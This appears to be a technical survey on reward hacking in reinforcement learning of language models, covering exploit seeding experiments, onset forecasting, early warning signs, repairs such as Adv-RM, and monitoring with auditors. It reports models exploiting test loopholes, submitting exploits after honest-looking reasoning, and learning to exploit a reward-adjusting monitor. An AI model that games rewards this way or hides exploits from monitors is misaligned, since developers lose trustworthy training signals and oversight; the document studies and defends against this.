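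MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave the model knowledge of exploits either by describing them in the prompt or by first training it on synthetic documents, such as articles and blog posts, that discussed them. In the second version, the later prompts did not mention the exploits. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated both versions with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Their coding environment had three loopholes, including a command that ends the program before the tests run.

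With the prompt version, all four models learned to exploit at most penalty strengths, even though the prompt told them not to. For the document version, Golechha and colleagues trained the models on about 70,000 documents. After this training, the models exploited very rarely without hints, while the original models never did. During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models then learned to exploit in both of their runs, but GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b did not in either of theirs. When the models had both the documents and the prompt, all of them learned to exploit.

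Yudelson and Ivanov's GPT-OSS-120b learned to exploit from reinforcement learning alone, so the failure with documents was not a fixed property of that model.

### Seeding an exploit on purpose

These experiments suggest a test for an exploit from the list. The analyst seeds the exploit by raising its rate in the starting policy to several known levels, then runs the planned training recipe from each level and tracks the rate.

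1. Collect working examples of the exploit in the policy's own style, for instance by describing the exploit in the prompt and then deleting the description.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the starting policy on a mixture of these and honest answers. Save checkpoints as the exploit becomes more common.
3. Measure each checkpoint's exploit rate by sampling, and choose several, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Ten thousand samples would contain about ten exploits at the lowest of these rates, enough for a rough estimate.
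4. Train each chosen checkpoint with the planned recipe and several random seeds, and record the exploit rate, failed attempts and the true reward.

The measurement in step 3 matters because the share of exploits in the data is a poor guide to how often the policy produces them. In Khalifa and colleagues' main experiment, exploits made up 1.2% of the data, but the models' exploit rate was still near zero.

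Seeding at several rates can reveal a threshold. Suppose each step multiplies the exploit's probability p by 1 − δ, because training strengthens other behaviour, and each hit multiplies it by m. A step with B rollouts contains pB hits on average, so the log-probability changes by an average of

pB ln m + ln(1 − δ)

per step. For small δ, the exploit therefore tends to grow only if

p > δ / (B ln m)

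If the probability shrinks by 1% per step and each hit multiplies it by 1.5 (both figures are made up), the threshold is about one in 10,000 with 256 rollouts per step and about one in 650 with 16. A test with smaller batches could therefore show an exploit dying out when the full run would amplify it, so the test should keep the planned batch size.

The test needs three controls. In the first, the analyst fine-tunes a copy of the model on the same number of honest answers to measure the effect of fine-tuning alone, as in Khalifa and colleagues' run with clean data. In the second, the analyst trains a seeded copy with a verifier that does not reward the exploit, to check whether the exploit spreads for some other reason, such as the instability in Li and colleagues' runs. In the third, the analyst seeds a behavior that is certain to earn reward, such as using one of Prime Intellect's hidden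 words. If that behavior does not spread, the test is too short or too weak to show anything about the exploit.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The exploit grows from every rate | The reward sustains it at all the tested rates |
| It grows only from the higher rates | A threshold lies between the tested rates, and the planned run would have to cross it by chance or drift |
| It shrinks from every rate | The reward does not sustain this version under this recipe |
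| It grows without earning credit | Something other than its own reward is spreading it |

If a seeded exploit becomes more frequent during training, the reward would sustain it once the policy used it often enough, but an unseeded run may never discover it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exploited 96.3% of the time after seeding and almost never without it, so an analyst who relied on the seeded run would have raised a false alarm about the unseeded one. Analysts have to estimate the probability of discovery from other evidence, such as sampling or importance sampling, though importance sampling has large errors.

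Seeding also affects which exploit spreads. The seeded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test in nearly every exploit, whereas the unseeded Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct always changed the target instead. The models differ in size, so seeding may not be the only cause, but a policy would naturally copy the method in its examples. Seeding one member of an exploit class reveals little about the others, so analysts should seed the most natural version as well as the one the search found.

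If a seeded exploit shrinks during training, that is moderately reassuring, provided the experiment covered a wide range of seeding rates. Llama-3.2-3B would have looked fairly resistant if Khalifa and colleagues had stopped at a rate of 1.2%. The length of the run matters too. Golechha and colleagues saw an Olmo model learn to exploit, lose nearly all its reward, and then learn to exploit again more firmly, which they can't explain. If they had ended the run after the reward fell, the exploit would have seemed to be gone.

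The analyst should measure the exploit rate with a strict verifier rather than by reading the policy's reasoning. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs with a KL penalty, the models reasoned as if solving the problem honestly and then submitted an exploit.

### How many runs, and which ones reach print

A single run is weak evidence of how often a recipe leads to an exploit. If k independent runs all avoid it, the 95% upper limit on the chance that the next run exploits is 1 − 0.05^(1/k). The limit is 78% for the two runs of GPT-OSS-120b after document training, and would be 26% for ten runs. If five of ten runs collapse, the true rate could still be from about 19% to 81%.

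The number of collapsed runs also depends on how collapse is defined. Li and colleagues' threshold of 200 accepted wrong answers is only 2.5% of a run's outputs. In two of the three GSM8K runs that crossed it, about 80% of the answers the judge accepted were correct. The exploit had clearly taken over only in the third. Their three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy had 96, 164 and 191 accepted wrong answers, so none counts as a collapse, though one came close. Publishing the exploit rate for every seed avoids most of this problem.

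Researchers often study training runs because the model exploited its reward. Zhao and colleagues began their project after a run collapsed. Golechha and colleagues saw consistent exploitation only after they changed the training data and made other adjustments. They chose problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%, and for the document version they increased the group size to encourage exploration. EleutherAI moved to GPT-OSS because Qwen exploited too slowly. These choices are sensible for studying what happens after a model starts to exploit, but they make the published runs a biased sample for estimating how often models exploit rewards in ordinary runs.

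Selective publication can make exploits look much more common than they are. Suppose that the policy exploits the reward in 20 of 100 training runs, and that researchers publish 80% of those runs but only 10% of the others. The literature would then contain 16 runs with an exploit and eight without, so the proportion with an exploit would appear to be two-thirds instead of one-fifth. Missed exploits bias the literature in the other direction, because a developer who measures only the proxy reward may record an exploiting run as a success. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

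Selection can also mislead within a single project. The Wordle author eventually built exploiting policies by fine-tuning on a scripted player. One passed the author's test for exploiting, with its true score falling by 0.051. Its weights had not been saved, so the author made the evaluation less noisy and repeated the recipe twice. The true score changed by −0.002 and +0.002, and the author withdrew the result. If the original weights had been saved, a lucky measurement might have left that policy on record as a proven exploiter.

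An analyst can avoid much of this by fixing the number of seeds, the length of the runs and the definition of success before starting, and by reporting every run. When using other people's results, they should look for runs that missed an exploit as well as those that found one, and give most weight to experiments with a training recipe similar to the one they plan to use.

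## Forecasting when an exploit takes over, and checking again during training

If a run is likely to find and reinforce an exploit, the analyst also needs to know when the exploit will take over. An exploit that would take over at step 600 matters little if the run stops at step 400. Forecasts made before training can estimate this timing, but they rely on the starting policy, so the analyst has to check again as the policy changes.

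### A simulator fitted to small runs

Deng and colleagues built SimHack to forecast onset without running the planned recipe. It does not imitate the language model itself. For each training prompt, it tracks only the probabilities that a rollout is correct, that it exploits the verifier, and that it does something else. Each simulated step goes as follows:

1. The recipe determines which prompts come up and how many rollouts each gets. SimHack draws the outcomes at random from its current probabilities.
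2. It calculates the advantage of each outcome as GRPO would.
3. It uses these advantages to adjust the probabilities on every prompt, including prompts outside the batch.

For the adjustment, SimHack uses the logit of exploiting relative to "other", ln(p_exploit/p_other). It stores the starting value and an offset, Δ, which begins at zero and holds everything that training has changed since. Correct answers have their own offset. Leaving out a term that smooths the updates over time, one step changes an offset to

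Δ_new = (1 + ηA)Δ + ηb

Here η varies with the learning rate. The multiplicative term, A, strengthens or weakens earlier changes, and b adds a new change even where Δ is zero. A and b both depend on the batch's advantages and on fitted coefficients for how strongly a behaviour on one prompt affects behaviour on another.

Suppose the starting policy solves a prompt 20% of the time, exploits it 1% of the time and does something else 79% of the time. Earlier steps have raised the exploit's offset to 0.5 and left the other offset at zero, so the exploit rate is now 1.6%. The next batch doesn't include this prompt, but a rollout on another prompt exploits, which gives A = 0.1 and b = 0.4 with η = 1 (all invented numbers). The new offset is 1.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.95. The starting odds relative to "other" were 0.01266 for exploiting and 0.253 for solving, so the new exploit rate is

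0.01266 · e^0.95 / (0.01266 · e^0.95 + 0.253 + 1) ≈ 2.5%

The chance that a group of 16 rollouts on this prompt contains an exploit has risen from 23% to 34%, even though the policy has not attempted the prompt again. Running the simulation many times gives a distribution of onset times.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The 325 real runs trained Qwen3-0.6B or Qwen3-4B and produced more than 19 million rollouts. In 305 of them, the policy could overwrite the tests, as in Wong and colleagues' experiment. In the other 20, the prompt was to write minimal code that passed the examples shown, and the policy could hard-code those examples. The detector counted a program as hard-coded only if it passed every example and none of the remaining tests, so it labeled most genuine but buggy attempts "other".

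For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6B model under one recipe. They then forecast eight recipes for the 4B model and compared the forecasts with real runs. For comparison, they also used five real runs of each recipe to predict five others.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between predicted and real onsets | 0.85 | 0.67 |
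| Loss on the forecast of early onsets | 7.9% | 8.3% |

SimHack can beat real runs here because a median of five runs is noisy, while each SimHack forecast used 100 simulated runs. For one recipe, both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because none of its runs reached onset. Deng and colleagues recorded the final step as the onset for such runs. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

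The last row shows the error in forecasting the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, with late forecasts penalized four times as heavily as early ones. This is the most useful measure for a cautious analyst, and SimHack did barely better on it than five real runs. All eight recipes also used the overwriting loophole. For hard-coding, Deng and colleagues compared predicted and real trajectories but gave no error figure.

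They also used SimHack to choose the order of the training prompts. They designed several orderings by hand to delay exploiting, kept the four with the best forecasts, and trained on them. Exploiting began 96.6% later on average than with four simpler orderings, and accuracy before that point was 4.7% higher in relative terms. They didn't train on the orderings that SimHack rejected, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from SimHack's selection and how much from the designs themselves.

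The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, against 49 for one run of the 4B model, so the method saves compute once it avoids about three such runs. This estimate excludes the compute needed to measure the starting policy, for which Deng and colleagues took 1,024 samples on each of 992 problems, or about a million in total. By comparison, an average 4B run at the default settings has about 50,000 rollouts.

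### Why a more common exploit can take over later

In Prime Intellect's planted-word runs, which used the same prompt and recipe, words that were more common at the start mostly took over sooner. But Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher initial exploit rate could take much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate.

One reason may be that some exploits spread more easily between prompts. Among programs that passed only the visible examples, obvious hard-coding was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong solutions. It came to dominate, perhaps because hard-coding works on any problem, whereas a bug that happens to fit the examples helps on only one. SimHack's fitted numbers can be used to rank prompts by how strongly exploiting them spreads to others. The top-ranked prompt was a grid-colouring problem for which the policy had written code that returned fixed answers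 for three inputs and zero for everything else.

Onset came earlier with more rollouts per prompt, probably because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit. However, Deng and colleagues measured onset in steps, and a step with groups of 64 has four times as many rollouts. If onset came in half as many steps, the policy would still have needed twice as many rollouts to reach it. Larger groups are therefore not necessarily riskier for a fixed number of rollouts.

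Putting easy prompts first also led to an earlier onset of the exploit than many other orderings did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering groups the hard prompts at the end, where few correct answers compete with the exploit.

### What SimHack cannot forecast

SimHack needs reference runs in which the exploit appears, a detector that recognizes it, and a planned run that uses the same pool of prompts. An unlisted exploit falls under "other", so a forecast of late onset does not cover it.

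If a listed exploit never appears in the initial samples, its measured probability is zero, which has no logarithm, so SimHack replaces it with a small positive number. The forecast then depends partly on that arbitrary number, which could be far too high for an exploit that is a string of gibberish. SimHack is therefore suited to estimating when a known and reasonably common exploit will spread, but it can't show whether training would ever reach a very rare one.

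### Forecasts without reference runs

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which exploit would spread first without having seen any of them spread. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with language models as judges. Some of these judges accept answers as empty as a single "{". For each of 14 families of exploit, Lyu and colleagues calculated an exposure, the number of rewarded exploits to expect per step:

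exposure = N × p × a

N is the number of rollouts per step, p is the exploit's rate in the starting policy, and a is the share of cases the judge accepts. In one run with 256 rollouts per step, the policy claimed in 2.13% of rollouts that an "advanced" method had confirmed its answer, and the judge accepted 61% of these claims. Another kind of empty claim appeared in only 0.59% of rollouts, but the judge accepted it 90% of the time. The exposures, N × p × a, were 3.3 and 1.4, and the claim about an "advanced" method spread first, as predicted.

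Only 19 of the starting model's 174,760 answers belonged to any of the 14 exploit families, and no exploit took off within 300 steps in the three control runs without seeding. Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded the exploits through fine-tuning. An exploit took off in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time it was the one with the highest exposure. Predicting from the judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified the right exploit in only six of those runs. In ten further runs, Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions beforehand and named the right exploit in nine.

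Timing was harder to predict. Onset fell within the forecast window in all nine of those runs, but the windows were wide. One, for example, ran from step 44 to step 153. In the six runs with only two seeded exploits, onset also came earlier than predicted, at 62% to 73% of the forecast step.

The timing formula doesn't transfer well to other recipes either. It is ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 ln(exposure), where t is the step at which the exploit's share of outputs has risen by five percentage points. Wong and colleagues' Qwen3-4B had an initial rate of 0.09%, which means an exposure of at most 0.23. The formula predicts onset after about 1,300 steps for that model, but onset came after only 80 to 100. The two recipes differ in many ways, including a learning rate about 70 times higher in the Qwen3-4B run, so an analyst would have to refit the formula for each kind of recipe.

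Exploits spread only in the runs on hard problems, which supports Deng and colleagues' explanation of the easy-first result. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems and nearly two-thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

Exposure did not predict what happened after the first exploit had spread. In three of the six two-exploit runs, the other exploit took off 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. The judge accepted the later exploit more often. This gave it little benefit while most groups contained ordinary answers, but once the first exploit filled the groups, only an exploit with a higher acceptance rate could still gain. A forecast from the starting policy would have missed these takeovers, so there is good reason to repeat the checks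 during training.

### Warning signs while the exploit rate is low

The first steps of a run contain some information about later exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or certain words. Exploiting began in six of eight setups, between steps 68 and 478.

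Using data from the first 60 steps, before any exploiting took off, they divided the odds of the feature appearing in successful answers by its odds of appearing in unsuccessful ones. On instruction-following tasks, runs with higher ratios began exploiting sooner. Ratios of 1.09, 0.86 and 0.53 preceded onsets at steps 116, 301 and 478, respectively. The three exploiting runs on medical questions followed the same pattern. Six runs is a small sample, but chance alone would produce this order in both sets only one time in 36. The likely explanation is that training reinforces good answers along with whatever tends to accompany them.

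Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for signs in the model's ability to explain exploits. They call this ability PRIME, an acronym of the title (unrelated to Prime Intellect). They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems whose tests had three known flaws. One flaw let the program return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer.

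At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of problems with finished solutions. They asked it whether each solution was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The researchers also looked for the same three abilities in the model's activations from before it replied.

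| Sign | Step at which it appears in replies | Step at which it appears in activations |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing whether a solution is correct | 27 | 22 |
| Predicting what the tests will accept | 47 | 43 |
| Explaining how a solution fools the tests | 103 | 96 |
| Exploiting in at least 25% of rollouts | 164 | – |

The activations gave slightly more warning, but Beigi and colleagues found the relevant directions using a checkpoint from step 200, after exploiting had become common. An analyst watching a first run would not have that checkpoint yet. Asking the model directly is more practical, and it also revealed more than the reasoning the model wrote during training, which omitted about a third of the exploit mechanisms it could explain when asked.

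To forecast exploitation, Beigi and colleagues combined the three abilities into one score, the share of known exploits for which the model did well on all three questions. The score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before the exploit rate passed 25%. They then compared 200 checkpoints from before onset. Checkpoints with a high score but an exploit rate below 5% reached an average rate of 37% within 20 steps, while those with a low score but a rate of 15% to 30% reached only 25%. Ranking these two groups by their current exploit rate would have put them in the wrong order.

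The evidence comes from one kind of environment, and Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, so the 40-step warning may not carry over to others. The accidental exploits that EleutherAI found also suggest that a policy can exploit a reward without being able to explain how, so a low score is weak reassurance.

A model's score can stay high after its exploit rate falls. When Beigi and colleagues switched an exploiting model to the true reward, its exploit rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps on the true reward, they restored the flawed tests, and the exploit rate passed 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A low exploit rate after a repair therefore doesn't mean the policy has returned to its original state.

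### Repeating the checks from saved checkpoints

The warning signs depend on the exploit and the kind of task. A more general approach is to treat each saved checkpoint as a new starting policy and repeat the reachability checks on it.

1. **Prepare the list.** Before training, choose several natural members of each exploit class and a harmless control text of similar length and style for each. If the control becomes just as probable as the exploit during training, the change probably has little to do with the exploit.
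2. **Rescore every exploit.** At each checkpoint, add up the log-probabilities of each member's tokens on a fixed sample of training prompts. If the policy reasons before answering, let the checkpoint write its own reasoning first, score the exploit after it, and average the probabilities over many samples of reasoning.
3. **Plot the trend.** Convert each class's total probability to nats of surprisal and plot it against the training step, together with the logarithm of the number of rollouts that remain.
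4. **Repeat the search.** Run a few thousand new rollouts through both the training verifier and a stricter one. Start any search that edits text from the current policy's answers. Score new finds on the earlier checkpoints as well, which gives them a trend immediately.
5. **Compare with the remaining rollouts.** Estimate the expected number of hits at the current rate, and again on the assumption that the trend continues.

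When combining prompts, the analyst should average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. If an exploit has a surprisal of 8 nats on one prompt and 60 nats on 99 others, its average probability corresponds to 12.6 nats, and nearly all of that probability comes from the one favourable prompt. Averaging the surprisals instead gives about 59.5 nats, which would make the exploit seem out of reach.

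Suppose that a run has 400 steps of 256 rollouts, and that an exploit's surprisal falls from 60 nats to 15 over three checkpoints:

| Step | Surprisal | Rollouts left | Expected hits if the rate stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 nats | 102,400 | 9 × 10⁻²² |
| 100 | 36 nats | 76,800 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 200 | 15 nats | 51,200 | 0.016 |

Dismissing the exploit at step 0 was reasonable. At step 200, it still has only a 0.3% chance of appearing in 10,000 new samples if its probability stays the same. But its surprisal fell by 0.21 nats per step between the last two checkpoints. If that decline continues, the expected number of hits will reach one near step 238, leaving about 160 steps for the exploit to spread.

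The trend may not continue. The exploit could have become more likely only because the policy learned to write valid code, in which case the exploit's surprisal might level off at 15 nats. Waiting for the next regular checkpoint at step 300 would be risky, so the analyst should check again at step 220. A surprisal near 15 nats would suggest that it has stopped falling. A surprisal near 10.8 nats would mean about one exploit in 49,000 rollouts, with 46,080 rollouts left.

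Such a trend is more trustworthy for some exploits than for others. Lyu and colleagues also made forecasts from the total log-probability of each exploit's usual wording instead of the sampled rates. These forecasts separated exploits that spread from those that didn't about as well as forecasts from sampled rates, with an AUC of 0.976. With the average log-probability per token, the AUC fell to 0.543, close to guessing, so the analyst should use the total.

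By contrast, the trend in log-probability had no predictive value for EleutherAI's exploiting programs, and importance sampling did much better. Lyu and colleagues' exploits were mostly short, fixed phrases that fine-tuning had taught the model to write as its whole answer, so one wording represented most of the class. For exploits that can take many forms, the analyst should score several versions, each placed after the checkpoint's own reasoning, and give more weight to importance sampling where there is enough compute for it.

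A change to the training run calls for an immediate extra check, whatever the schedule. When Beigi and colleagues fixed two of the three flaws in their tests partway through training, the policy switched to exploiting the third. It became better at explaining that exploit only 12 to 17 steps before it began using the exploit more, so checkpoints 100 steps apart would probably have missed the warning.

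## Deciding which exploits to repair

The checks give the analyst probabilities, which still have to lead to a decision about each exploit. Let p be the probability that the planned run reaches the exploit, H the harm if it does, and C the cost of repairing it. The analyst should repair the exploit when

pH > C

In a small experiment, H may be only the compute for a wasted run. If the developers would release the policy without noticing the problem, H includes whatever the policy does wrong after release. C covers collecting examples, retraining or patching the reward function, and checking that it still works.

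### A list of 200 exploits

Suppose a search finds 200 exploits and the run would reach 10 of them. Used as a screen, the checks flag 70% of the reachable exploits and wrongly flag 5% of the other 190. On average, they flag 16.5 exploits, of which 7 are reachable and 9.5 are not. They leave 183.5 unflagged, including 3 that the run would reach.

| Plan | Total cost | If H = 2C | If H = 20C | If H = 100C |
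|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair nothing | 10H | 20C | 200C | 1,000C |
| Repair the flagged exploits | 16.5C + 3H | 22.5C | 76.5C | 316.5C |
| Repair everything | 200C | 200C | 200C | 200C |

Under the rule, flagged exploits aren't worth repairing if H is below about 2.4C, because each has a 42% chance of being reachable. An unflagged exploit has a chance of about one in 61, so repairing everything is better than repairing only the flagged exploits when H exceeds about 61C. Above that threshold, three missed exploits outweigh 183.5 repairs.

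The thresholds depend heavily on numbers that the analyst rarely knows. If the screen caught 90% of the reachable exploits, the upper threshold would rise from 61 repairs to about 180. If only 2 of the 200 exploits were reachable and the screen still caught 70%, the upper threshold would rise to about 315. EleutherAI's early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude, so a screen that relied on such estimates could miss far more than 30% of the reachable exploits.

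None of the three plans repairs exploits that the search never found. The harm from these exploits adds the same amount to each plan's total, so it doesn't affect which total is lowest, but it limits how much harm repairing every exploit the search found can prevent.

The totals also assume that each exploit does separate harm. Suppose instead that each reachable exploit has an independent 50% chance of ruining the run, and that a ruined run does harm H however many exploits contributed. The chance of a ruined run is 99.9% with all ten exploits in place and still 87.5% with the three that remain after the flagged ones are repaired. Repairing the flagged exploits is then worthwhile only if H is above about 133C, and repairing everything becomes the best plan above about 210C. If the search had also missed five reachable exploits, the run would have a 97% chance of ruin even after 200 repairs.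 Something similar happened when Beigi, Jin and Huang fixed two of the three flaws in their tests and the policy switched to exploiting the third. A partial repair is most valuable when it leaves few reachable exploits.

### Repairs that cover many exploits

One repair may close a whole class of exploits. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found could fill a list with thousands of strings that all trigger the same flaw. If 150 of the unflagged exploits in the example shared a flaw that one repair could close, repairing the rest of the list would take 34.5 repairs instead of 183.5. The threshold for repairing everything would fall from 61C to 11.5C.

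Zhao and colleagues tried a broad repair after their policy collapsed to "Thought Process:". They took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini answer them, kept only the first sentence of each answer and labelled it as incorrect. They then fine-tuned a judge on these examples and 160,000 ordinary ones. None of the ten short replies in their test appeared in the new examples, yet the repaired 7-billion-parameter judge accepted them only 0.1% of the time on average. The repair worked on punctuation, although the new examples were all sentences.

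However, most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. The original Qwen model accepted the ten replies 12.6% of the time, and a version fine-tuned on only the 160,000 ordinary examples accepted them 1.1% of the time. The extra 20,000 examples made more difference to the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. They did little damage to ordinary judging. The repaired judge's agreement with people was 0.90, compared with 0.91 without the extra examples, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

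Some repairs need no training. Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference answer. On GSM8K, this reduced a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge's average acceptance rate for the ten replies from 87.6% to zero. On a dataset of more open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judging answers to such questions often requires seeing the question.

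*HARVE* (2026) proposes editing the reward model directly. Many reward models compute the score in their last step by multiplying the internal activations by a vector called the reward head. HARVE uses a small set of paired good and exploiting answers to find the directions in the activations that are associated with exploiting, then removes those directions from the reward head. In tests on eight reward models, this improved robustness more than fine-tuning did and preserved general accuracy. The edit takes little work, so it lowers C a lot, but it could remove useful information if good answers vary along the same directions.

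Training on rephrased answers might cover many exploits too, but the evidence conflicts. *reWordBench* (2025) trained reward models to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase, and found that this also made them more robust to other kinds of rewording. When Tamber and colleagues tried a similar method, it gave little protection. The difference may come from the tests, since *reWordBench* applied fixed transformations, whereas Tamber and colleagues kept editing each answer for up to 512 steps until it fooled the reward model.

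### Repairs that do damage

A repair can make the reward function worse. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Omni-Judge, a judge built on a Llama model, to reject strings that their search had found using other Llama models. They sorted the strings into nine classes by form and tried samples of different sizes. The middle columns below give the share of wrong answers for which the judge accepted at least one string as a replacement.

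| Strings used in the repair | Wrong answers accepted, Llama strings | Wrong answers accepted, strings from other model families | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 30.4% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| 10, covering all nine classes | 0.1% | 4.0% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| All 265, with equal weight for each class | 0.2% | 10.0% | 100% |

When repaired with five strings, the judge rejected about one in six correct answers. When repaired with fifty, it resisted nearly all the Llama strings but became far more vulnerable to strings from other families than before the repair. Li and colleagues attribute this to the mix of examples, because 41 of the 50 strings came from two classes. However, they trained each version only once, so chance may have contributed, and a judge based on Qwen did not show the effect.

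The analyst should therefore include likely damage in C. After a repair, the analyst should check for damage by testing the reward function on ordinary good answers and on exploits from a search that was not used in the repair.

### Adv-RM

Adversarial reinforcement learning can supply the examples for a repair. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to find outputs that one reward model scores highly and another scores badly. Their method, Adv-RM, works as follows:

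1. The attacking policy, which starts as an ordinary chat model, answers prompts. The target reward model gives each answer a score R₁ and a second reward model gives it R₂, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. If R₁ is above the starting policy's average for that prompt, the attacker's reward is R₁ − λR₂. If not, the reward is R₁ minus a constant, which makes it lower than any reward in the first case.
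3. A filter keeps the answers that pass this threshold and on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
4. Each of these answers becomes the rejected half of a pair, with a better-than-average answer from the starting policy as the preferred half. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. They attack the new reward model and repeat the process.

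They tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, an answer that scores +1 on the target and −2 on the second model earns the attacker 21, while an answer that scores +1 on both earns −9. The attacker therefore learns to look for answers that the second model scores very low.

Adv-RM needs no human labels because it treats strong disagreement between two reward models as a sign of poor quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption in a synthetic setting, using a larger reward model as the true reward. The correlation between disagreement and true quality was −0.70 among the attacker's answers but only −0.05 among ordinary answers, so disagreement is a poor guide to the quality of ordinary answers. Adv-RM also misses any exploit that both reward models score highly.

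The attacks worked on large public reward models. Human evaluators agreed that the attacker's answer was worse than the alternative in 100% of the pairs for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the Llama model to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to answers without punctuation. A policy could plausibly write answers that repeat the prompt or leave out punctuation.

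After two rounds of repair, the attack no longer succeeded, and downstream training stayed stable for longer. In the experiments with real preference data, language models judged the policies' answers to 128 prompts. Policies trained against the repaired reward model stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. In the synthetic setting, the policies' peak quality improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. The repaired reward model scored 84.0 on the original RewardBench, compared with 83.3 without the repair.

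Work by Bukharin and colleagues suggests that repairing exploits ordinary training rarely reaches can protect against those it does reach. In the synthetic setting, they ran ordinary training for three times as many steps as it took to produce the best policy. On new prompts, only 1.3% of the resulting policy's attempts counted as exploits under a strict test that required high proxy reward and very low true reward, compared with 100% for Adv-RM. Repairing the exploits Adv-RM found still reduced reward hacking in ordinary training.

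Part of the benefit may come from adding almost any kind of bad answer, because an alternative repair that used answers to unrelated prompts as the rejected examples was also quite effective. About 1,000 pairs gave the best policies. Adding more pairs made the policies worse, probably because the attacker's answers were too alike.

Ordinary training took 224 GPU-hours, 192 for the policy and 32 for the reward model. Two rounds of Adv-RM raised the total to 672. If the only harm from an exploit is a wasted policy run, the extra 448 hours are worthwhile only if the repair saves at least 2.3 runs. The repair makes more sense if several projects will use the reward model, or if a hacked policy might reach users.

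### Monitoring as a third choice

Instead of repairing an exploit, the analyst can leave it in place and watch for it during training. In the example with 200 exploits, suppose monitoring costs as much as 20 repairs and catches 80% of takeovers early, and that each early catch costs 5 repairs' worth of compute to undo. Repairing the flagged exploits and monitoring for the rest then costs

16.5C + 20C + 3(0.2H + 0.8 × 5C) = 48.5C + 0.6H

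With H = 100C, the total is 108.5C, compared with 316.5C without monitoring and 200C for repairing everything. Repairing everything now becomes the cheaper plan only when H is above about 250C. (These monitoring figures are invented, and a monitor that misses half of all takeovers would be worth much less.)

Unlike a repair plan, a monitor that compares the proxy reward with a stricter measure can also catch exploits that nobody listed. It works best when harm builds up slowly and the developers can return to an earlier checkpoint. It is a poor choice when a single exploit, such as an attack on a real computer system, could do lasting damage.

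The monitor can also change the reward during training. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) first train a "Hacker" policy to exploit a fixed reward model, while an "Auditor" learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. During the main training run, the Auditor lowers the reward for answers that look like exploits. An Auditor trained on one kind of task also helped suppress exploits on others.

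Once the Auditor's output affects the reward, it becomes part of the proxy reward, and the policy can learn to exploit the Auditor's mistakes. An alarm that only pauses the run doesn't create an incentive to exploit its mistakes. If developers use an Auditor, they should keep a separate check that has no influence on training.

### Whether to repair exploits that look unreachable

A strange exploit may be worth repairing because it shows a region where the preference data did little to limit the reward model's scores, and reinforcement learning may reach other outputs in that region much more easily. The Adv-RM results give this argument some support. However, the space of possible gibberish is enormous, and a repair may train the reward model to reject one odd pattern without making its scores more accurate elsewhere. It is best to look first for more natural text that triggers the same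 flaw. If ordinary text does, the exploit counts as reachable anyway, but the case for repair is weaker if a thorough search finds only gibberish.

A new starting policy, a longer run or a different prompt can also make an old estimate of whether training will reach an exploit worthless. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* describes a related problem, in which a checker trained on a fixed set of mistakes falls behind as the model it checks improves and makes subtler errors. Even so, developers can leave some exploits unrepaired for now and rescore the list at each checkpoint. Rescoring takes far less work than retraining the reward model, and it shows which exploits training has become more likely to reach. Repairing early makes more sense when the developers can't pause the run, or when a repair would take longer than the exploit would take to spread.

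Reuse is a stronger reason to repair every exploit. If 50 runs use the same reward model, each unflagged exploit has 50 chances to do harm, and the threshold for repairing everything falls from 61C to about 1.2C per run. The runs needn't be independent for this to hold, because expected harms add up regardless. Some of those runs may also optimise much harder than the first. This matters most for published reward models, since their developers can't know what training recipes other people will use. For a reward model with one planned use, a good record of the unrepaired exploits may be enough, as long as it stays with the model.

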